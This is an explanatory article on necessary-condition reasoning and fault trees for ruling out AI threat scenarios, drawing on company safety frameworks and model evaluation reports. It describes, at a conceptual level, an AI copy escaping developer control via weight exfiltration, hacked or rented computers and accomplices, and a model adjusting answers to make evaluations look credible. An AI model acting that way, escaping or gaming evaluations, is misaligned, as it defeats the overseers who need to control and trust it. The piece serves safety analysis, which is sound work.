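# Necessary-condition reasoning about AI threat scenarios

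## What a missing or a present component can show

Necessary-condition reasoning is a way to work out whether an AI system could cause a particular harm. Researchers describe how the harm would come about, list what it would require, and test whether the system has each item on the list. If the system lacks a required item, they can rule out that harm for that system. If the system has the item, they learn much less. AI companies rely on this reasoning when they decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and that new laws increasingly refer to them.

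### Scenarios, components and tests

A threat scenario is a stated sequence of events in which an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, a specified harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy that governs the company's most capable models, contains a dozen of them. In one, a well-resourced group of skilled people obtains a high-impact biological or chemical agent and scales up its production. In another, an AI system disables or corrupts the software that monitors it.

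Researchers can't test an AI threat scenario by letting it happen, so they break it into components and test those. Engineers often draw this kind of breakdown as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. A component is any capability, such as skill at finding exploitable flaws in software, any disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, or any circumstance. Circumstances can lie outside the model. For nuclear weapons, Meta judges that the strong bottleneck is access to materials, rather than expert information of the kind a model could provide.

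A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with a scored set of tasks. Testers combine it with elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Meta's testers, for example, may retrain a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They also give it tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), then read the records of its attempts for failures that someone could easily fix.

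METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that most company policies name capability levels that would pose severe risk and compare evaluation results with them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines these thresholds as capabilities "relevant to a threat scenario". Relevance is a weaker condition than necessity, because a capability can help an attacker a good deal without being required. If a capability is not required, its absence does not rule out the attack.

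### Two inferences, one of them valid

A necessary condition is one that an event cannot happen without. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees the event. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to start, but it is not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. Only fuel, a charged battery, a working starter motor, everything else the engine needs, and someone to turn the key would together be sufficient. A driver who finds the tank empty therefore knows that the car will not start, but finding fuel in it rules out only one reason the car might not start.

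The same two inferences apply to a threat scenario S and one of its components C.

| | Component missing | Component present |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | S requires C | S requires C |
| Finding | C is absent | C is present |
| Conclusion | S cannot happen | S will happen |
| Valid? | Yes | No |

An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If scenario S requires component C, it is valid to infer from C's absence that S does not happen (*modus tollens*), but invalid to infer from C's presence that S happens (*affirming the consequent*). The necessity claim, "S requires C", means that C is present whenever S happens. It does not establish how often C is present without S, which for many components is nearly always. Meta lists doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialty among the capabilities behind its chemical and biological scenarios, and many people have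 such knowledge but never attack anyone. Finding C removes one possible barrier and may make S somewhat more probable, but S still requires every other component on the list.

Tests are better at establishing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of GPT-4, which at first seemed unable to play Minecraft but played it effectively once researchers supplied suitable scaffolding. Ruling out a scenario because a capability is missing therefore depends on a finding that no evaluation can establish beyond doubt. For this reason, ruling out a scenario in practice means showing that it cannot happen, or that it is improbable enough to disregard, for a given system,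 setting and period.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists faced the same asymmetry when explaining single historical events, such as the outbreak of a war, on which they could not experiment. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted tests of a hypothesis by how much passing or failing would prove. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does little to confirm it. His example was a murder inquiry that asks whether the accused was in the state on the day of the crime. Having been elsewhere clears the accused, but anyone who was in the state that day remains a suspect.

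A smoking-gun test works in the opposite direction. A witness who sees the suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot gives nearly conclusive evidence of guilt, but the lack of such a witness does not clear the suspect, because few murderers are seen this way. David Collier (2011) and James Mahoney (2012) later restated the tests in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. Passing a hoop test is necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis to be true, while passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary. Mahoney added that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others, and that passing a harder one gives a hypothesis more support.

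For AI, the hypothesis is that a particular system could carry out the scenario, and a test for a necessary component is a hoop test. Meta sketches one for harm done through physical machinery, such as swarms of drones. The model has to fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a specific piece of furniture inside a house. If it fails simple or moderately difficult tasks like this in simulation, Meta may rule out that it could do them in the real world. If it succeeds, Meta does not propose to conclude that the model could direct an attack. The next step would be a trial in a controlled physical environment, which Meta describes as another rule-out, so it would be a second, stricter hoop test.

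### The reasoning in Meta's framework

The first version of Meta's policy, then named the Frontier AI Framework, came close to stating the deductive argument outright. Meta (2025) wrote that its threat scenarios describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" to a catastrophe, and that it tests whether a model uniquely enables that part. If the model does not, Meta reasoned, nobody can use it to bring about the catastrophe, because the essential part is still a barrier. If the model does, Meta did not infer that the catastrophe would follow, but committed to pausing development while it looked for other barriers further along the pathway. Meta called its opening round of evaluations an "absence validation test", which checked whether the model performed well enough on the listed capabilities to make the scenario possible.

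The word "uniquely" left a gap in this argument. By Meta's definition, a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies each release a model that can supply the essential part, neither model supplies it uniquely, yet the part is no longer a barrier for anyone with access to either. The step from "does not uniquely enable" to "cannot be used" therefore holds only as long as nothing else can supply the part. Meta partly addressed this by limiting the framework to outcomes that existing tools could not already produce, but that limit shifts as other organizations' technology changes.

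Version 2, dated April 7, 2026, no longer contains the passage about an essential part. Meta now asks mainly whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The older phrase remains in one branch of the definition of critical risk, the highest of the framework's three levels. The new standard closes the gap, since two models can both be material factors. It also makes it harder to rule a model out. A model can be a material factor in an attack without having every capability the attack needs, because the people using it may supply the rest. Showing that the model lacks a necessary capability is therefore enough only if nobody and nothing else in the scenario can provide it.

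Meta nonetheless still centres its testing on absence, describing its evaluations as a suite "designed to validate the absence of risk". It runs more realistic tests only on models that do well on the early ones. For cyberattacks, the early tests are simple capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained exercises in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text. A model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta places it in the lowest risk level, "moderate or lower", and requires no realistic attack tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as "high" risk and gives it harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines behind standard defences. One complete compromise of a realistic corporate-scale network, without setting off an alarm, is enough to confirm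 the high rating.

The first stage is a hoop test, and the second is close to a smoking gun. The 75% threshold also matters because capabilities come in degrees, which the bare logic leaves out. A model that solves 70% of the simple challenges clearly has some skill at breaking into computers. Its score rules out a real attack of the kind Meta has in mind only if such an attack requires more skill than that, so the necessary condition must be a certain level of skill rather than any skill at all.

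Two reports on successive models show what happens when a system passes a test for a necessary component. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the cyber risk of Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, as "moderate or lower", citing a substantial gap between its abilities and what the threat scenarios demand. With one attempt at each task, the model solved 65.4% of Cybench, a set of forty capture-the-flag challenges. It solved none of CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attack operations described in Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave the successor's scores as 92.9% on Cybench and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, and Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards.

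Meta had lost its reason for dismissing the scenario, but this did not show that the model can mount a major attack. The 0.5% score is evidence against this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26.0% on the same benchmark. Elsewhere in the July report, Meta makes the stronger claim that the model without safeguards demonstrated capabilities that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. A reader of such reports has to check whether the evidence shows a danger or only fails to exclude one.

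### Inability arguments and the alternatives

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out this category in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which applied safety cases, a practice from older safety-critical industries, to AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the practice arose after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that complying with design rules made a system safe. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

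Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability from three other grounds for calling an AI system safe. A control argument relies on safeguards to prevent harm from a system that may have dangerous capabilities. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will not misuse such capabilities even where it could. Deference applies to a more distant situation in which developers rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Stelling and colleagues list three grounds (inability, control and alignment), and alignment corresponds roughly to trustworthiness.

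In the inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The advantage is that nobody has to establish what the system would try to do or whether the safeguards would hold, but the argument weakens with every gain in capability. In its July decision, Meta could no longer appeal to inability for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and relied on safeguards such as refusals and monitoring of users' activity. For loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, it still held that the model lacked the necessary combination of capabilities and propensities. The model's score on a test of situational awareness, its grasp of its own circumstances, had risen from 29.3 to 55.1 since the previous version. That rise is consistent with Meta's position, because if a scenario needs several things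 at once, the absence of one still blocks it even when another has grown a great deal.

### The three premises of a rule-out

Anyone who rules out a scenario because a component is missing relies on three premises:

1. The component is necessary for the scenario.
2. The model lacks it.
3. Both of these remain true of the system as deployed.

Developers seldom write out the premises of such an argument. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, an April 2026 announcement, Meta stated that its evaluations confirm that Muse Spark "does not possess the level of autonomous capability needed to pose those risks", meaning risks of losing control of the model. The first premise, expressed by "needed", is that the risks require that level of autonomous capability. It would be false if something else could substitute for that capability. The second premise, that Muse Spark lacks the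 capability, rests on the evaluations, and "confirm" is a strong word for what they can show. Later that month, Meta acknowledged in a footnote to its full report that a sufficiently sophisticated model could in principle adjust its answers to make an evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot exclude this.

The announcement's sentence does not cover the third premise, which depends on what people do with the model after the tests. In April, Muse Spark ran inside Meta's own assistant. By July, outside developers could connect version 1.1 to their own tools and scaffolding, and Meta evaluated it again with that wider access in mind. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing the limits into the safety case. Their illustrative example includes one margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and another for further training with more than a tenth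 of the original computing power. The developer has to prepare a new case once developments exceed those margins, or when there is a new model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on October 12, but Meta's July finding about the missing ingredients for loss of control was about Muse Spark 1.1.

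## Writing the scenario precisely enough to test

A harm must be described precisely before anyone can judge whether it requires a particular component. Suppose the scenario is "An advanced AI escapes human control and causes serious harm." A researcher proposes that the model would have to copy itself to outside computers. A critic replies that it could do serious harm from inside its developer's own network. They can't resolve whether that would count as an escape, because the scenario doesn't define the term.

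The political scientists Braumoeller and Goertz, writing in 2000, describe a necessary condition as one that is present in every case of the outcome. *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online textbook on comparing cases in social science, notes that on a strict reading, a single case of the outcome without the condition can undermine the whole claim. Researchers therefore need to be able to tell whether a case counts as the outcome. If the outcome is "serious harm", anyone defending the claim can dismiss each counterexample as not serious enough.

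Vague descriptions are common in this field. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that people who warn of human extinction from AI mostly describe the risk in "comparatively vague" terms, with few concrete steps from present systems to catastrophe. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that even the more detailed scenarios published by companies and researchers usually leave out part of the chain from the source of the risk to the harm.

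### What a usable statement fixes

A testable scenario specifies who acts, what harm results and on what scale, which system is under test, what access it has, the setting, and the period. Each of these can change which components are necessary. A beginner would need help that a trained specialist can do without, and a small harm may require fewer resources than a large one. The system might be a bare model, which only generates text from text, or the same model with tools and memory, which can run programs and resume unfinished tasks. The product people use may therefore have skills that the bare model lacks.

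Access covers what the model can reach, such as the internet, and what its users can do to it, such as retraining it. The setting includes the security and monitoring around the system. The period matters because a short one rules out slow routes to harm, and because people find better ways of using a model after its release.

Companies have reason to examine the scenario of escape from control. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI added several research categories to its risk policy that April, including whether a model can seek to replicate itself or prevent shutdowns. The table compares the loose sentence about escape with one that researchers could test.

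| | Loose version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An advanced AI escapes human control and causes serious harm. | Within three months of release, a copy of the model runs for 30 days on computers its developer does not control. |
| Who acts | "An advanced AI" | The model, or any person who copies it or helps it without the developer's permission |
| Harm and size | "Serious harm" | One working copy, running for 30 days in a row |
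| System | Unstated | The released model with its tools and memory |
| Access | Unstated | Whatever the released product gives the model and its users |
| Setting | Unstated | The developer's ordinary commercial service, with its usual security |
| Period | Unstated | All 30 days fall within three months of release |

The entry on permission is needed because companies often license a model to run on a customer's or cloud provider's machines, which would otherwise count as an escape. The scenario also assumes that the developer has not published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone could legitimately run a copy of a published model. The 30-day minimum excludes a copy that somebody shuts down within the hour. A copy that lasts 29 days is hardly safer than one that lasts 30, but two people with the same evidence need a fixed cutoff to agree on whether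 the event happened.

Once a copy is running on outside computers, the developer can no longer reliably switch it off or correct it, and worse harm might follow. Testing for this event rather than the catastrophe itself is easier, but it limits what a negative finding covers, because a model could do great damage without leaving its developer's computers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes that possibility seriously. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that for some kinds of misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend), catastrophe through use outside the company is unlikely compared with catastrophe through use inside it.

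### Scope against strength

A narrow scenario makes a necessity claim easier to defend, because the scenario can come about in fewer ways. *Theory*, a chapter of an online guide to a research method called necessary condition analysis, describes a procedure for narrowing a claim. The researcher tries to imagine cases where the outcome occurs without the condition. If such cases are rare, the researcher narrows the claim to exclude them. The chapter's example is the claim that understanding English is necessary for reading the guide. Someone could translate the guide, so the claim is false as stated. It holds if restricted to people who read the original, but then it doesn't cover readers of a translation.

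The 30-day scenario can be narrowed in the same way. As worded, it does not require the model to be able to copy its own weights, because an employee or a thief could copy them. If the developer adds the words "without human help", the necessity claim becomes much more plausible, but the scenario no longer covers theft. If tests then showed that the model lacked this skill, they would rule out an unaided escape, but theft would be as likely as before. The restriction causes a problem only if it is left out when the result is reported, as when a summary shortens "cannot escape unaided" to "cannot escape".

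A revision to a security policy shows a similar exchange. Anthropic (2026) records a May 2025 amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that narrowed the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The standard is easier to meet with fewer adversaries in scope, but those insiders might still copy the weights in the 30-day scenario, and compliance with the standard is no evidence that they would fail.

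In *Set Relations in Social Research*, the sociologist Charles Ragin uses an example about sufficient conditions to show the drawback of narrow claims. Among American adults with excellent school records, high test scores, rich and educated parents and Ivy League degrees, perhaps every one avoids poverty. The claim is nearly perfect but matters little, because these people are a tiny fraction of all those who avoid poverty. The corresponding question about a narrow threat scenario is what share it covers of the ways the broader harm could happen. There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so the answer has to come from judgement.

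A broader scenario includes more routes to the harm, and each added route might not need the component. Sometimes broadening the component too restores the claim that it is necessary. In the guide's example, an apple pie requires neither green apples nor red ones, but it does require apples. Similarly, the 30-day scenario does not require the model to copy the weights, or an employee to copy them, but it does require that somebody or something copies them. *Analysis of necessity* warns that if researchers join enough alternatives with "or", the combination will eventually cover every case of the outcome, whether or not it means anything. A broader component is also harder to test, because an evaluation of the model can show that the model is unlikely to do the copying, but it can't show that nobody will.

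### Components that every system has

Broadening a scenario far enough leaves only components that almost anything an AI system does would require. Every AI catastrophe would require electricity, for example, but every working system has it, so testing for it never rules anything out. Social scientists call such a condition trivial. Ragin gives the example of grievances, which may be necessary for a social movement to organise but are almost always present. Freedom from government repression is a more informative condition, because movements often lack it.

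*Analysis of necessity* works through the classic case of air and fire with invented numbers. Air is present in 125 cases, and a fire burns in five of them. In another 25 cases somebody tries to light a fire without air, and none burns. Two measures describe this pattern:

- **Coverage** is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome: 5/125, or 4%.
- **Relevance of necessity** is the share of cases without the outcome that also lack the condition: 25/145, or about 17%.

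Schneider and Wagemann proposed the relevance measure in 2012 to correct Goertz's 2006 measure, which could exceed 1. Its general form is Σ(1 − X) / Σ(1 − min(X, Y)), where X and Y are each case's scores for the condition and the outcome, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). When every score is 0 or 1 and the outcome never occurs without the condition, the formula reduces to the simple share above.

Ragin judges the importance of a necessary condition by coverage. Low coverage means only that a tester learns little from finding the component, which is normal for a necessary condition, so it is no defect in a rule-out. A rule-out needs a component that some systems lack. If air had been present in all the cases, its relevance of necessity would have been zero. Braumoeller and Goertz check for the same thing with a chi-squared test of whether condition and outcome are statistically independent.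 When the outcome never occurs without the condition, the two are independent only if the condition is always present.

Whether a necessary condition is trivial depends on which cases the researcher counts. Air seems a trivial condition for fire to someone on Earth, but most of the universe has neither. For an AI scenario, the relevant cases are the systems that a tester might have to judge, and these change. The ability to write working code once separated some language models from others, but every leading model now has it. A researcher can check a component by trying to name a current or forthcoming system that lacks it. If nobody can, testing for it wastes effort. Cutting off the electricity, which every system needs, might still stop an attack, but that would be a safeguard, and an argument that relies on it is a control argument.

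### Components that restate the harm

A circular component has the opposite fault of being so close to the harm that testing for it amounts to testing for the harm itself. The plainest example is "able to cause the catastrophe". For the 30-day scenario, it would be "able to keep a copy running for 30 days outside the developer's control". Such a component is certainly necessary, but only by definition, as being an unmarried man is necessary for being a bachelor (an example from Shaffer's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*). It defeats the purpose of breaking the scenario down, because researchers still have to test the whole scenario.

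Statistics will not reveal the fault. If a component is present exactly when the harm happens, its coverage is 100% and its relevance of necessity is 1, the highest possible value, so the worst component on the list would score perfectly.

A tester should be able to describe the component without mentioning the harm, and to measure it on a task that stops well short of the harm. The *Theory* chapter adds that, for any causal claim of necessity, the condition has to come before the outcome, and the researcher has to explain why the outcome fails without it and why nothing else could make up for its absence. If the component is circular, the researcher can only repeat its definition. "Able to obtain computing power without the developer's help" is better because it names something that comes earlier and that a tester could examine separately. A researcher can then ask whether it is really necessary,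 and the answer could be no.

Circular wording is often hard to spot. Words such as "sufficient", "dangerous" and "needed" can define a capability by the harm it would make possible. For example, Meta's statement that Muse Spark lacked the level of autonomy "needed to pose those risks" is true by definition of any model that cannot pose them. The statement is testable only if Meta specifies the level independently of the risks, for instance as a score on a set of tasks.

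### How published scenarios compare

Wordings published in 2025 and 2026 tend to be clearest about the type of harm and least clear about its size. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks on whether they define a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. Every company scored below 25%, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

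Some thresholds do name an actor. One that Anthropic added in March 2025 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and applies to a model that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs". That phrase excludes both lone attackers and the richest states, though "substantially" leaves the amount of help open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks three areas of capability that create new risks of severe harm, including a combined biological and chemical one. Each area could be part of many scenarios, so an analyst has to add an actor, a setting and a period before asking which conditions are necessary. The same applies to cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four areas in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to match new legal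 requirements.

Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability scores as measures of risk. They see a capability as a source of risk, and argue that analyses built on capabilities often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm arises. Chin's pathway models include some of this information. For CBRN risks, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is "mass injury and loss of lives". Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional and whether it originates with people, AI systems or both. The seven dimensions don't include the time period or the system's access, and ruling out a scenario depends heavily on both.

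A threshold can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. The difference affects which components are necessary. A shortage of computing power could hold back overall progress even if researchers became twice as productive, so extra computing power might be necessary under the first reading but not the second. In April, version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement in capabilities.

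Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in May, reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to follow the company's threat model more closely, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect on July 8. The August risk report has separate headings for the threat model, the specific pathways, the models covered and the definitions, and presents the adequacy of its threat modelling as a claim to defend. That makes it easier to see which scenario a finding belongs to. When a company rewords a threshold, an older necessity claim carries over automatically only if every case that meets the new wording would also have met the old wording. Otherwise, someone has to check whether the added cases could happen without the component.

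## Drawing the scenario as a fault tree

A scenario precise enough to test can still happen in more than one way. In the 30-day scenario, the copy might run on computers that are rented, hacked, or provided by a sympathiser. One route may require a component that the others don't, so researchers need to see all the routes together to tell what the scenario itself requires. Fault trees are a standard way to do this.

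According to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (San Martín Silva and López Droguett, 2024), engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 and first used them to analyse a ballistic missile. The first large-scale use came in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names that study as an inspiration for work on AI.

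### From the top event to a formula

The analyst begins with the top event, the unwanted outcome, and asks what would cause it. The analyst puts each answer on the level below and asks the same question about it, stopping at basic events, which need no further breakdown. Gates connect the levels. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, defines the two main kinds. The event above an AND gate occurs if all the events below the gate occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if any event below the gate occurs.

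Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, give a small example from an oil and gas pipeline. One kind of corrosion requires water AND an acid medium, and the acid medium can be hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide. Keeping water out of the pipe prevents this corrosion, but keeping only oxygen out does not, because either of the other gases can still provide the acid medium.

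In engineering, the basic events are usually failures of parts. In a threat scenario they are the scenario's components, and a basic event "occurs" when its component is present. The tree for the 30-day scenario has five:

- Top event: a copy runs for 30 days outside the developer's control. This requires all of the following (AND):
  - W: a copy of the model's weights exists outside the developer's systems.
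  - K: the copy stays in operation once it has started, because nobody shuts it down and no fault stops it.
  - Computing power, which requires at least one of the following (OR):
    - M: enough money to rent the computers
    - H: unauthorised access to somebody else's computers
    - A: a human accomplice who provides computers

K nearly restates the top event. A tester can assess K separately by supplying the weights and the computers, then checking whether the copy survives other people's attempts to find it and switch it off.

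Written as a formula, with T for the top event, the tree is:

T = W AND K AND (M OR H OR A)

Engineers call this the structure function. It determines whether the top event occurs, given which components are present. Five components can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the top event occurs in the seven that include W, K and at least one source of computing power.

### Cut sets and path sets

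The number of combinations doubles with each added component. Thirty components have more than a billion combinations, which is too many to read through, so analysts look for the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of components that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if none of them can be dropped.

The top-down method finds these sets by substitution. The analyst starts with the formula for the top event, replaces each intermediate event with the formula for the gate beneath it, and multiplies out the brackets. With C for computing power, the steps are:

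1. T = W AND K AND C
2. T = W AND K AND (M OR H OR A)
3. T = (W AND K AND M) OR (W AND K AND H) OR (W AND K AND A)

The last step uses the distributive law, just as 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4. Each bracket in the result is a cut set, so the cut sets are {W, K, M}, {W, K, H} and {W, K, A}.

All three cut sets are minimal, but expansion often leaves sets that are not. Suppose an analyst adds a branch in which the copy has both rented and hacked computers. Its cut set is {W, K, M, H}, which contains {W, K, M}. Since M already means enough money for all the computers, H adds nothing, and the analyst can delete the larger set by the absorption law, X OR (X AND Y) = X. If the money covered only half of the computers and hacking supplied the other half, the combination would be a separate route and would need its own components.

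Two analysts may draw the same scenario differently. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Nottingham, gives the example of a system whose minimal cut sets are {B, D} and {A, B, C}. One analyst could join the two sets with an OR gate, while another could write B AND (D OR (A AND C)). Both trees have the same minimal cut sets, so comparing those sets shows whether the analysts disagree about the scenario or only about the layout.

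A path set is a set of components whose joint absence prevents the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do so. To find the path sets, the analyst swaps AND and OR throughout the tree and reads each letter as the absence of its component. The top event does not occur if W is absent, if K is absent, or if M, H and A are all absent, so the minimal path sets are {W}, {K} and {M, H, A}.

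### Which components are necessary

A component is necessary within a fault tree exactly when it belongs to every minimal cut set, or equivalently, when it forms a path set by itself.

The proof assumes that the top event can happen and that the tree is coherent, meaning that adding a component never prevents a top event that would otherwise occur. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that standard fault trees, including all built only from AND and OR gates, are coherent. Let c be any component.

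1. Suppose c is necessary. The top event occurs when the members of a minimal cut set are present and nothing else is. Since it cannot occur without c, c must be one of those members. The same holds for every minimal cut set.
2. Suppose c belongs to every minimal cut set, and imagine that some set of components without c could bring about the top event. Drop members of that set until none can be spared. What remains is a minimal cut set without c, which contradicts the assumption. So no set without c brings about the top event, and even the set of all the other components fails to. The absence of c alone is enough for prevention, which makes {c} a path set.
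3. Suppose {c} is a path set. The top event then does not occur even when every other component is present. Because the tree is coherent, it does not occur with fewer of them either. The top event never occurs without c, so c is necessary.

In the 30-day tree, W and K belong to all three minimal cut sets, while M, H and A belong to one each. A researcher can rule out the scenario by establishing that W is absent, whereas ruling it out through M would also require showing that H and A are absent.

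Some trees are not coherent. San Martín Silva and López Droguett give the example of a pump failure that prevents an explosion by cutting off fuel to a failing engine. In an AI scenario, a break-in could similarly set off an alarm that leads investigators to a copy of the AI running on rented computers. Step 3 of the proof fails for such trees, because the top event might not occur with all the other components present but still occur with fewer of them. Checking whether a component belongs to every minimal cut set remains a sound test.

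The result also depends on where the analyst stops dividing events, which *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) calls the limit of resolution. An analyst could split W according to whether the model, an employee or a thief copies the weights. Putting those three events under an OR gate gives nine minimal cut sets, each with one way of copying, one source of computing power and K. The model copies its own weights in only three of the nine, so a test showing that it can't do so leaves six ways for the scenario to happen.

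### What the probabilities add

The tree needs probabilities as well as logic to show how much it helps to remove a component that is not necessary. The probabilities below are invented and assume independence, meaning that the presence of one component does not change the probability of another.

| Component | Probability | Minimal cut sets that include it | Probability of the top event without it |
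|---|---|---|---|
| W (weights outside) | 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| K (stays in operation) | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| M (money) | 0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0.037 |
| H (unauthorised access) | 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 0.058 |
| A (accomplice) | 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 0.046 |

The probability that no source of computing power is available is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378, so the probability of at least one is 0.622. Multiplying by the probabilities of W and K gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.0622 for the top event, or about 6%.

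Money (M) is the most likely source of computing power, but removing it still leaves the probability of the top event at 0.037, about three-fifths of the original, whereas removing W reduces it to zero. If a safeguard only makes a component less likely, halving the probability of W halves the probability of the top event, to 0.0311, while halving the probability of M reduces it by only a fifth, to 0.0496.

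A quicker method is to add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. These are 0.04 for {W, K, M}, 0.01 for {W, K, H} and 0.03 for {W, K, A}, for a total of 0.08. The sum is too high because it counts some outcomes more than once, such as those in which the copy has both money and an accomplice. It is an upper bound that is close to the true probability when every cut set is improbable, but it can be far off otherwise. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, ten independent minimal cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each add up to 1, while the true probability is 0.65.

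When trying to rule out a scenario, it is safer to overestimate its probability. But the sum of the cut sets' probabilities is an upper bound only for the routes in the tree, and only if those probabilities are right.

### Conditions that close a single route

The model would need money only on the route that uses rented computers, but saying "the model would need money" makes money sound necessary for the whole scenario. M, H and A all seem like requirements, and people often talk about them that way.

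The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a condition of this kind an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) opens with an example in which experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have produced the fire without the short circuit.

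Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. He wrote the full set of causes as a formula, "ABC or DEF or GHI", in which each group is sufficient for the fire and has no redundant member. These groups correspond to minimal cut sets. In the 30-day tree, M is an INUS condition. It is a necessary part of {W, K, M}, which is sufficient for the top event but unnecessary, because the event could also occur through {W, K, H} or {W, K, A}.

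By Mackie's definition, W and K are INUS conditions too. He allowed that one condition might belong to every sufficient group, in which case it is also necessary. M, H and A are INUS conditions but are not necessary, and finding one of them absent rules out only one route. Many capabilities that people describe as prerequisites for an AI catastrophe are of this kind, so a report that a model lacks one should state which route that rules out.

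An investigation after an incident can make a condition that was necessary on that occasion look necessary in general. Suppose a copy of a model ran for 30 days on rented computers, with no break-in and no accomplice. The investigators could fairly write that it would not have happened without the money. Mackie called such a condition "necessary *post factum*", meaning that it was part of every sufficient group of conditions present on that occasion. If the developer responded only by making it harder for a copy to pay for computers, the next copy could still run on hacked ones.

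Mackie's account also explains why the tree has no branch for electricity. The question "What causes influenza?" can mean "Given that the virus is present, why do some people fall ill and others not?" The virus is then part of the background, which Mackie called the causal field. Electricity is likewise part of the causal field of the 30-day tree.

### Fault trees of AI scenarios

The best-known fault tree for AI covers the most extreme scenario. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled how an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect might take control from humanity and cause a catastrophe. Their scenario begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly. The catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold:

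- It is possible for self-improvement to produce a superintelligence.
- Humans create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

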